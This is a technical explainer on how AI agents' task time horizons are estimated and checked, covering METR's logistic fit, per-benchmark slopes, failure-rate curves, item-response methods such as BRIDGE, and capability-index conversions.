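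However, the conversion doesn't determine when models reach each score. One reply pointed out that whether a new model continues the trend depends on when it solves an additional task. If the best score had stayed at 66% for two years, the same calculation would have produced a flat line. shash42 came to accept that the logistic curve probably doesn't matter, and guessed that the trend would have broken only if models had stopped improving for months.

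The logarithmic scale also has some empirical support. One of METR's authors argues that a benchmark's tasks don't need to be perfectly evenly spaced as long as they cover many orders of magnitude. He or she also argues that human time grows exponentially with complexity because a complex task often consists of several simpler ones, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the shop, buying food and driving back. This is plausible for many tasks, but it doesn't show that doubling the horizon is equally valuable everywhere on the scale. The same author would not expect an assistant with twice the horizon to feel twice as good.

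#### Too few tasks near the horizon

shash42's other complaints concern the data. Only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all of those between two and four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, and most came from security contests. A company could therefore raise its horizon by training on security problems, perhaps without intending to influence METR's results.

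The effect of a few extra successes depends on the number of tasks per doubling of task length. Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling. If the spacing is similar above and below that range and the slope is fixed, one extra success adds about a seventh of a doubling, which lengthens the horizon by about 10%. Two add about 22%. These changes are noticeable when comparing rival models but small compared with years of exponential growth. A company that trained successfully on a whole category of tasks could lengthen its model's horizon much more.

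An author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and limited range of tasks are among the main reasons for caution. A month later, METR (2026) published a note on the measure's limitations, complaining that many readers overstate its precision.

shash42 also doubted that length predicts success once METR's very short tasks are left out. Another commenter redid the analysis without them. Each doubling of length still lowered the average success rate by about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 on the full suite, but length explained only 51% of the variation between tasks instead of 83%. METR's author replied that a narrower range naturally has this effect. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, even if it were an excellent predictor over a wider range.

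### Converting scores from many benchmarks

Researchers can avoid assuming a slope for each benchmark by combining results from many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a single capability score for each model from its results across benchmarks, then compares these scores with METR's horizons for the same models. The capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The fitted relationship is

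time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score, so each increase of about 0.19 in C corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

This conversion doesn't require human times for the other benchmarks, and it can give a rough horizon for a model that METR has never tested. But it always estimates the model's horizon on METR's software tasks. A model with a high capability score would get a long horizon even if it could barely operate a desktop computer, so the conversion can't replace the single-score method for comparing domains.

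## Testing whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Every inferred horizon depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This assumption has three parts. First, the time a task takes people has to predict whether a model succeeds. Second, each doubling of that time has to add the same amount of difficulty, so that a model's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. Third, the slope of that line has to be about the same for every model, or researchers can't use one slope for all of them.

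Tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for AI. Copying 300 addresses into a spreadsheet and finding a subtle bug might each take a person an hour, but a model could copy the addresses in seconds and never find the bug. The logistic curve is standard in item response theory, the statistics that test designers use to relate people's ability to the difficulty of exam questions. METR adds the assumption that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, which needs testing on each new benchmark.

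### Fitting the slope

If a benchmark has separate scores for groups of tasks, researchers can estimate β instead of assuming it. Suppose that group k has n_k tasks, that a model completes a share s_k of them, and that the curve predicts a share p_k. The log-likelihood of the scores is

Σ n_k [s_k ln p_k + (1 − s_k) ln(1 − p_k)]

METR finds the values of h and β that maximize this sum. With task-level results, each task is its own group.

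If a model solves 90% of 8-minute problems, 60% of 20-minute problems and 40% of 40-minute problems, with equal numbers of each, no logistic curve passes through all three scores. The best fit has β = 1.08 and a horizon of 29 minutes, and predicts 88%, 64% and 38%. With only two groups, a curve would fit the scores perfectly even if the premise were false, so checking the shape requires at least three.

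METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope β below 0.25, so that each doubling of task length multiplies their odds of failure by less than 1.28. With a slope of 0.25, a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would still complete 32% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 77 seconds. Its "one-hour horizon" would be a very poor guide to what it can do. Video-MME fails this test because video length barely affects success on it. On the benchmarks it keeps, METR also leaves out individual models with slopes below 0.25.

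The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and it ignores the margin of error. On a test of 200 questions whose lengths have a standard deviation of one doubling, the 95% margin of error on the slope is roughly ±0.4 for a model that scores 85%, so a true slope of 0.6 could easily come out near 0.25. Requiring a low slope for more than half the models helps less than it seems to, because they all answer the same questions and an unlucky selection affects them all.

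Poor time estimates can also push a benchmark below the cut-off. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR found that 80% of researchers' estimates for its own tasks were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings. If the true lengths on a benchmark have a standard deviation of only one doubling, random errors of that size would reduce a slope of 0.6 to about 0.18. On METR's suite, where lengths span about 16 doublings, the same errors would reduce it by only about a tenth. A slope below 0.25 may therefore mean only that human time was measured poorly, not that it is irrelevant in the domain.

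METR could not run the test on some benchmarks. It would most like task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench, to see how strongly length and difficulty are related. Published scores allow a rough estimate for OSWorld. GPT-4V completed 16.8% of tasks shorter than a minute and 4.6% of those longer than three minutes. If typical tasks in these groups take 30 seconds and six minutes, β is about 0.4, which is lower than on METR's suite but well above the cut-off. This estimate comes from one weak model with a limit on its number of steps, so β for current agents could be quite different.

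### Slopes by benchmark

The slopes METR could estimate differed a lot between benchmarks. LiveCodeBench had a much steeper slope than METR's software suite. On both of these and on Mock AIME, strong and weak models had similar slopes, as the third part of the premise requires.

On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, question length strongly affected the success of GPT-4 Turbo, an older and weaker model, but hardly affected that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models, whose scores were near the maximum, did little worse on long questions than on short ones. METR concludes that it can't robustly measure these models' time horizons on this benchmark. It also warns that the data are noisy throughout because the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of lengths.

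Faulty answer keys could produce this pattern. Suppose that questions take either 10 or 80 minutes, that the true slope is 0.6 for every model, and that 5% of the answer keys are wrong at each length. Leaving guessing aside, a weak model with a 20-minute horizon and a strong one with a 20-hour horizon would get these results:

| Model | Answer keys | Score at 10 min | Score at 80 min | Fitted slope |
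|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | all correct | 65% | 23% | 0.60 |
| Weak | 5% wrong | 61% | 22% | 0.58 |
| Strong | all correct | 98% | 91% | 0.60 |
| Strong | 5% wrong | 94% | 87% | 0.27 |

The weak model fails most of the long questions, so faulty answer keys have little effect on its results. The strong model has so few real failures that faulty keys cause most of the points it loses on short questions, and its slope falls almost to METR's cut-off.

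METR hasn't established that label noise is the cause, but it proposes an item-response analysis of GPQA Diamond to find out. If the answer keys are wrong, strong models should fail the same questions and often agree on the same "incorrect" answer, whereas their wrong answers should vary more if the questions are merely obscure. The stable slopes on Mock AIME are consistent with the label-noise explanation, since thousands of students take the real contest and would probably notice a wrong answer in the official key.

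### Telling slope and length apart

LiveCodeBench's steep slope could mean that length matters more there, or that METR underestimated how much longer the hard problems take. Success rates alone can't distinguish these. If easy problems take t₁ and hard ones t₂, and a model solves shares s₁ and s₂ of them, the curve gives

logit(s₁) − logit(s₂) = β log₂(t₂/t₁)

The scores determine the left-hand side, but they determine only the product of the two factors on the right, the slope and the number of doublings between easy and hard. Half the slope with twice as many doublings gives exactly the same scores.

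METR notes that LiveCodeBench would have the same slope as its own suite, 0.6, if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of the five times it assumed. METR shows LiveCodeBench's fitted slope only on a chart, but you can calculate it from these figures. Multiplying 0.6 by log₂ 40 gives about 3.2, and dividing that by log₂ 5 gives a slope of about 1.4. The 3.2 is the difference in log-odds between hard and easy problems, so the odds of failure are about 24 times as high on hard problems, whatever their lengths.

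A model that solves 90% of the easy problems would then solve about 27% of the hard ones. The table shows what this implies if the easy problems take eight minutes and only the time the hard ones take is uncertain.

| Hard problems take | Ratio to easy | Slope β | Model's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 5 | 1.4 | 24 min |
| 1 h 20 min | 10 | 0.96 | 39 min |
| 2 h 40 min | 20 | 0.74 | 1 h 3 min |
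| 5 h 20 min | 40 | 0.60 | 1 h 41 min |

METR thinks a ratio of 40 is unlikely, and more than five hours seems far too long for a typical interview problem. Something other than length may make these problems hard. For example, a problem may depend on a trick that many people never see, even though it takes two minutes to write down once you have seen it.

But part of the difference probably comes from how METR estimated the times. On AIME, the success correction raised the ratio of the longest question to the shortest from five to 49. METR applied no such correction to LiveCodeBench. If a typical programmer solves nearly all the easy problems but only half of the hard ones, the correction would raise LiveCodeBench's ratio from five to about ten and lower its slope to just under 1. For the ratio to reach 40, the programmer would have to fail seven out of eight hard problems. Without the correction,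 Mock AIME's slope would be roughly 2.4 times as steep.

Comparing slopes between benchmarks therefore also means comparing their time estimates. Timing a dozen programmers on some easy and hard problems would settle much of the question for LiveCodeBench and cost far less than timing them on the whole benchmark.

### Checking for a straight line

METR's suite covers a wide enough range of task lengths to test whether each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used its results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their baseline was the logistic curve logit(p) = α_j − β log₂ t, where p is the probability that model j succeeds at a task of length t, α_j is the model's ability, and β is a slope shared by all models. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a monotone spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces that never goes down, and is the same for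 all models. If each doubling added exactly the same difficulty, the fitted f would be a straight line.

Their second model gives each task a latent difficulty, inferred from which AI models succeed at it. This difficulty is the sum of f(log₂ t), an adjustment for the task's family, and an adjustment for the task itself. Two tasks that both take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty, and the results show by how much.

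The second model also accounts for agreement between repeated runs. If runs were independent with the baseline's success rates, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they did 83% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

The fitted curve is close to straight for very short tasks and for long ones, and nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. To check that this shape wasn't just overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both new models beat the baseline on all 12. METR had earlier tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model instead of using the results of all 26 to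 fit one shared curve.

Much of the improvement came from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch hardly affects their estimated horizons.

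The flat stretch in METR's curve could matter more for public benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench and AIME, where many problems take between two and 30 minutes. But LiveCodeBench's steep slope suggests that the flat stretch reflects METR's choice of tasks, not how human time relates to difficulty in general. If so, researchers can't use METR's curve to correct the horizons of other benchmarks.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the ability scores from their second model, which are not converted into hours. After they rescaled the scores to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible, the scores matched those horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own horizons did. METR's horizons therefore seem to be a good measure of general ability on its suite, even where their conversion into human time is doubtful.

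Human time strongly predicts AI success across METR's suite as a whole, but the relationship may be weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, based on thousands of workers' evaluations, which found that human time only weakly predicted success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

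### How much modelling choices matter

Fitting the same data in different ways shows how much each assumption affects the result. METR reported in its March 2026 note that its software had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Among earlier models, it had a larger effect on the 80% horizons.

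METR then tried about a dozen alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of its suite. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% one, which means they made the curve steeper.

METR also tried to remove the effect of errors in the human times. These errors tend to make the strongest models' horizons too long, because METR often overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. If a model completes a "20-hour" task that really takes ten hours, it gets too much credit. METR added more random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no errors.

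The table compares the results for three curves. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The uncorrected figures are approximate.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for errors | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
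| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The corrected horizons are much closer together, which suggests that some of the disagreement between curves came from errors in human time. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the 50% horizon increased by anywhere from 0 to 150%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

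These changes mostly stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any modelling choice. Public benchmarks share this problem, and their estimates of how long tasks take humans are rougher.

#### Are slopes changing as models improve?

The table also shows that Opus 4.6's slope is flatter than the average. Its 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, which corresponds to β = 0.41. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, finds a similar slope of 0.40 for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.38 for METR's human participants. It also finds that slopes have been getting flatter over time, though the trend is noisy.

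A commenter on the reanalysis disputes this trend, citing ratios of the 50% to the 80% horizon that don't consistently rise or fall: 3.5 for GPT-3.5, 6.8 for o1 and 5.2 for GPT-5. These correspond to slopes of about 0.77, 0.50 and 0.58. The figures predate METR's correction of its software, so the true slopes were probably a little steeper.

Opus 4.6's flat slope is largely due to a few failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few flatten the whole curve. In METR's altered data without those failures, the 50% horizon is only about 4.5 times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.64, close to the average for earlier models. A shared slope therefore looks like the safer choice for now, but a real flattening among the newest models would be hard to detect with so few long tasks.

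### A constant failure rate

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple mechanism. A long task is a series of steps, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human time, success falls exponentially, as with the driver-assistance system whose failure rate never changes. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

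p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks completes 49% of two-hour tasks.

Ord's curve predicts that every model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), compared with 0.20 times for a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes and 15 minutes. Their ratio, 0.25, lies between the two predictions, and Ord considered it within the margin of error. He judged by eye that the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, and preferred it because it was simpler. He also called for a formal comparison.

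Later models fit his curve worse. The ratio was 0.19 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and about 0.1 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These models fail at short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, given how well they do on long ones.

Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model he tested, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He notes that an extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, but he found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model.

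Here is how the three curves compare for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success at 2 h | Success at 4 h | Success at 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 min | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 12 min | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 min | 35% | 20% | 9% |

The data rule out the first curve but don't show which of the other two is better. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven AI models better and the logistic fitted seven others better, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. The two also did about equally well in METR's tests on held-out task families.

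#### Why the failure rate seems to fall

A falling failure rate might mean that agents become more reliable once they have understood a task. Hamilton favours this kind of explanation and notes that people have an even lower k, about 0.37. People may be better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

But the rate can appear to fall even if it is constant on every task. Suppose a model has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Most failures on short tasks come from the harder half, and almost all successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord pointed out this possibility in his 2025 paper, for mixtures of tasks and for mixtures of people with different abilities.

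Repeated runs suggest that this mixing accounts for at least part of the effect. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, a model would succeed about half the time on each task near its horizon. But GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of such tasks. Some tasks are much easier for it than others of the same length. Ord's mechanism could therefore still be roughly right for individual tasks, even though his curve is wrong for the suite as a whole.

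#### Where the curves disagree

The logistic and Weibull models give similar time horizons near 50% success but very different ones at very high success rates. In Ord's comparison, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton thinks that telling the two models apart on very easy tasks would require more than 10,000 such tasks.

The curves start to disagree much earlier when horizons are inferred from a single score. If a model completes half of a set of 30-minute tasks, all three curves in the table give it a horizon of 30 minutes. If it completes 90%, its horizon is 3 hours 17 minutes with a constant failure rate, 6 hours 20 minutes with the logistic curve, and about 11.5 hours with the Weibull.

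## Inferring human time from which tasks models fail

If tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, then a task that most models fail probably takes people a long time. Researchers can therefore use models' results to estimate human times on a benchmark where nobody has timed people. They still need some timed tasks, because the results show which of two tasks is harder but not how many minutes either one takes.

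Nguyen and Fithian describe the general method. It first estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model from which tasks each model passes and fails. It then uses timed tasks to work out how difficulty rises with human time. A model's horizon is the human time at which the model has a 50% chance of success on a task of the expected difficulty. The idea is older than time horizons. The Lexile Framework similarly ties reading ability to an outside scale.

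### Difficulty, ability and discrimination

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, have rough human times to check the results against. The other two are MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, and GDPval, which has work tasks from 44 occupations.

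They used the two-parameter logistic model from item-response theory. The probability that a model completes a task is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The two are on the same scale, so p is 50% when they are equal. The second task parameter, a, is its discrimination, or how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, these figures are 62% and 38%.

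Item-response theory has an advantage over counting how many models solve each task, because it accounts for the strength of the models that attempted it. Suppose half of a group of models from 2023 solve one task, and half of a group from 2025 solve another. The success rates are the same, but the second task is harder because the 2025 models are stronger. Item-response theory can detect this if some models attempted tasks from both groups' sets.

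In BRIDGE, few models have results on both METR's timed tasks and the other benchmarks. The 14 models with results on METR's tasks range from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six of them also have results on SWE-bench Verified, one has results on Cybench, and none has results on MLE-bench or GDPval. The difficulty of a GDPval task can therefore be compared with that of METR's timed tasks only through other models that attempted SWE-bench Verified or Cybench, and any error in those links carries over to the comparison.

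To convert difficulty (b) into minutes, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between b and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The fit had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of b corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long, or about 1.18 doublings. If a task with b = 0 takes ten minutes, one with b = 1 would take 23 minutes and one with b = 3 almost two hours.

An R² of 0.81 is high, but METR's tasks span about 16 doublings in length. If their lengths are spread evenly over that range, the typical error for a single task is about two doublings. A task with a predicted time of 10 minutes could easily take 2.5 minutes or 40 minutes.

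### The argument for a logarithmic link

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line:

1. A model's log-odds of success on a task equal a(θ − b).
2. Capability, which they express as the odds of success, grows exponentially over time. The log-odds, and therefore θ, grow linearly.
3. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so b = θ for a task that a model completes half the time.
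4. Difficulty therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The conclusion also requires the human time of tasks at the frontier to grow exponentially, which exponential growth in the odds of success doesn't guarantee. For horizons to double every six months while θ rises by 1.7 units a year, each unit of difficulty must always correspond to the same 2.26-fold increase in human time. If tasks longer than a day turned out to be unusually hard for AI, θ could keep rising steadily while horizons grew more slowly.

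METR's trend could supply the missing premise, but the argument would then be somewhat circular, because METR calculates its horizons with a curve that already assumes a straight line. METR fitted exponential growth to 15 leading models with an R² of 0.98, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes this trend and proposes a competing hypothesis for the same models.

The fit to METR's tasks is better evidence than this argument for the link between difficulty and human time. But a good fit over 16 doublings can hide a range where the relationship is different, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. BRIDGE's predicted times for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval centre on four to 15 minutes, which is in the range where difficulty is least useful for estimating human time.

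### Tests against known times

SWE-bench Verified has no exact times, but annotators sorted its 500 problems into four ranges. Liu and colleagues checked how often BRIDGE's predicted time fell in the same range:

| Annotated time | Problems | Predictions in the right range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 min | 194 | 77% |
| 15 min to 1 h | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 h | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 h | 3 | 67% |

BRIDGE's predictions were correct 41.6% of the time, while assigning every problem to the second range would have been correct 52% of the time. But BRIDGE's median prediction rises from each range to the next, so it gives some information about which problems are longer, unlike assigning them all to one range. BRIDGE scored 0.23 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

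Most of the errors were probably underestimates, given where the predicted times centre. You would expect overestimates, because BRIDGE's scale comes from newcomers' times, while the annotations assume familiarity with the code. Training may explain why the predictions are too short. Many developers have built agents specifically for SWE-bench, and the solutions are public. Both make problems easier for AI but no quicker for people, and BRIDGE can't distinguish such problems from ones that take people less time.

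The Cybench results look much better. Liu and colleagues report that predictions for 12 of 13 tasks (92.3%) were within a factor of two of the first-solve time. Cybench has 40 tasks, but they left out those that no model had solved. With only 13 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 64% to almost 100%.

The R² was 0.45, so BRIDGE's typical error was about three quarters of the error from giving all 13 tasks the same average time. The high share of predictions within a factor of two may therefore be due in large part to the tasks having similar lengths. Only nine models attempted Cybench, so each task's difficulty was estimated from at most nine successes or failures.

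Leaving out unsolved tasks was reasonable, because if every model fails a task, the results only show that it is harder than anything those models can do, and it could take a human a day or a year. But this means BRIDGE can't time the tasks for which timed baselines are scarcest. Liu and colleagues' result on Cybench describes how well it works on the easiest third of the benchmark.

#### Comparison with simpler methods

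Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two alternatives. One was the success rate, which they converted to human time with a straight line fitted to METR's tasks, as they had done for BRIDGE. The other was to ask a language model, either Google's Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave it the task description and some examples with known times, and asked for an estimate in minutes. The results on Cybench were:

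| Method | Within a factor of two | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 12 of 13 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 13 | 0.19 |
| Success rate | 2 of 13 | −1.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 13 | −0.60 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every task the average time. The success rate made Cybench tasks look far too short, probably because mostly recent, strong models attempted them, while METR's results include models as old as GPT-2. Item-response theory is meant to solve this problem, and it seems to have helped a lot here.

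The comparison with language models is less fair. They ranked the Cybench tasks by length in roughly the right order but overestimated how long every task takes. Liu and colleagues could have corrected much of this by having the models estimate METR's tasks too and rescaling the answers, which would have given them the kind of calibration BRIDGE had. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 was right only 6.6% of the time, and it was wrong on all 455 problems that take under an hour. Its estimates also covered too narrow a range, which multiplying them by a constant wouldn't fix.

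#### Benchmarks with nothing to check against

For MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues used 38 of the 75 competitions and counted each as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry, and winning a medal. BRIDGE estimates that a valid entry takes from under a minute to several hours, while most medals take between four and 64 hours. Liu and colleagues consider this a sign that the estimates are sensible. But this order is expected, because an entry that wins a medal must also be valid, so models can't win medals more often than they submit valid entries. The estimated times are plausible but untested.

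The GDPval times look doubtful. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect their real work, so 4 to 15 minutes seems short for many of them. Gemini 3 Pro judged the models' results, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5 without seeing an expert's answer, and a score of 4 counted as success. If it was too generous, too many attempts would count as successes and BRIDGE would underestimate how long the tasks take.

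### The six-month doubling time

To estimate growth, Liu and colleagues took the best model from each two-month period and converted its ability into hours. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours with Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. They see this as independent support for METR's trend.

It is only partly independent, because the conversion uses METR's human times and much of the evidence about the earlier models comes from METR's own tasks. The later models do add new evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's ability, for instance, comes entirely from its SWE-bench Verified results. If models had stopped improving on that benchmark, the trend would have flattened.

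The two-hour figure is too low by METR's measure, which put Opus 4.5's horizon at roughly four and a half hours, about twice GPT-5's. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues fitted their line to predict human time from difficulty. When two quantities are imperfectly related, the best line depends on which one is being predicted. Theirs is right for estimating how long a particular task takes, but estimating a horizon requires finding the human time at which tasks are, on average, as difficult as the model can manage. Nguyen and Fithian's recipe does this by predicting difficulty from human time and then inverting the result.

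The second line is steeper by a factor of 1/R², so each unit of difficulty would correspond to 1.18/0.81 = 1.45 doublings. Tasks would become 2.7 times as long with each unit, instead of 2.26 times, and the doubling time would fall from six months to 4.9. Both lines pass through the average task. If that task takes about five minutes, a two-hour horizon on the first line becomes 4.2 hours on the second. This is close to METR's figure, although the match could be a coincidence.

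### Converting a capability index

Most leaderboards don't publish the task-level results that BRIDGE needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to overall scores. A model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much difficulty varies among its tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To convert capability into hours, they used METR's horizons for models instead of human times for tasks, fitting the line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checking it on the rest.

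The formula given earlier, e^(3.69C − 4.58), yields a horizon in minutes. For three well-known models, it gives:

| Model | Capability C | Converted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 59 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 h 1 min | 2 h 17 min |

Combining benchmarks works better than using most of them alone. The same conversion had an R² of 0.85 with the combined measure, 0.75 with GPQA Diamond scores alone, and a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though its tasks are among the most similar to METR's.

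The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of C on a different scale. According to Epoch AI, the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon roughly held when the index launched. Epoch AI later reported that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By the five-point rule, the horizon would be doubling every 4.3 months. The 90% interval for o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and the horizon implied by the top of that interval is about one and a half times the one implied by the bottom.

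#### Predictions for newer models

The conversion is attractive because METR can't measure every model and sometimes publishes a horizon long after a model's release. Several people have therefore used the index to predict METR's results, which also lets them check the method on models that weren't used to fit it.

In December 2025, Epoch predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Eseandre Mordi. METR reported much longer horizons for at least two of them, with roughly 4.5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). METR later made a correction that shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, but GPT-5.2's would still be at least one and a half times Epoch's prediction.

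Predictions for Anthropic's 2026 models were wrong in the opposite direction. Anthropic publishes a chart of its own version of the index, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch compared values read off this chart with METR's horizons. The R² was above 0.99 for 50% horizons. The fitted line gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours.

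METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR could test only the second prediction, and it measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In a follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant points out that METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index applied to the version released in April. This difference is a plausible explanation, since the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests, but METR would have to test the released version to confirm it.

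The follow-up also shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it recalculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the predictions for Mythos Preview fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. Opus 4.8's predicted 50% horizon was 20 hours, again too long for METR to check reliably.

These predictions were wrong by a factor of up to about two, even though some of the fits had a near-perfect R². Because the horizons range from minutes to many hours, a high R² doesn't show how accurately the line will predict the next model's horizon. The conversion is good enough to tell a two-hour horizon from a 20-hour one, but not to rank two leading models.

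### One conversion for every domain

Like the index conversion, BRIDGE assumes that tasks equally hard for AI take people equally long, whatever the domain. It therefore can't show that AI, relative to people, is better at one kind of work than another.

If models fail a two-minute desktop task as often as a one-hour programming task, BRIDGE would give both tasks a human time of one hour. A model that completes half of the tasks of each kind would then get a one-hour horizon in both domains, even though its desktop horizon is two minutes.

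In symbols, suppose the true relationship in a domain is

log₂ h = mb + k + d

where m and k come from METR's software tasks and d is how many doublings longer or shorter tasks in that domain are for people at the same difficulty. A model's true horizon is found by setting b equal to θ, so it depends on d. BRIDGE leaves d out. More results from models wouldn't help to estimate it, because the probability of success, σ(a(θ − b)), doesn't contain human time at all.

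The horizons that Liu and colleagues report for the best models show the effect:

| Benchmark | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Average discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 1.4 h | 54 min | 3.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.0 h | 44 min | 1.80 |
| MLE-bench | 2.5 h | 1.1 h | 3.15 |
| GDPval | 1.8 h | 20 min | 1.10 |

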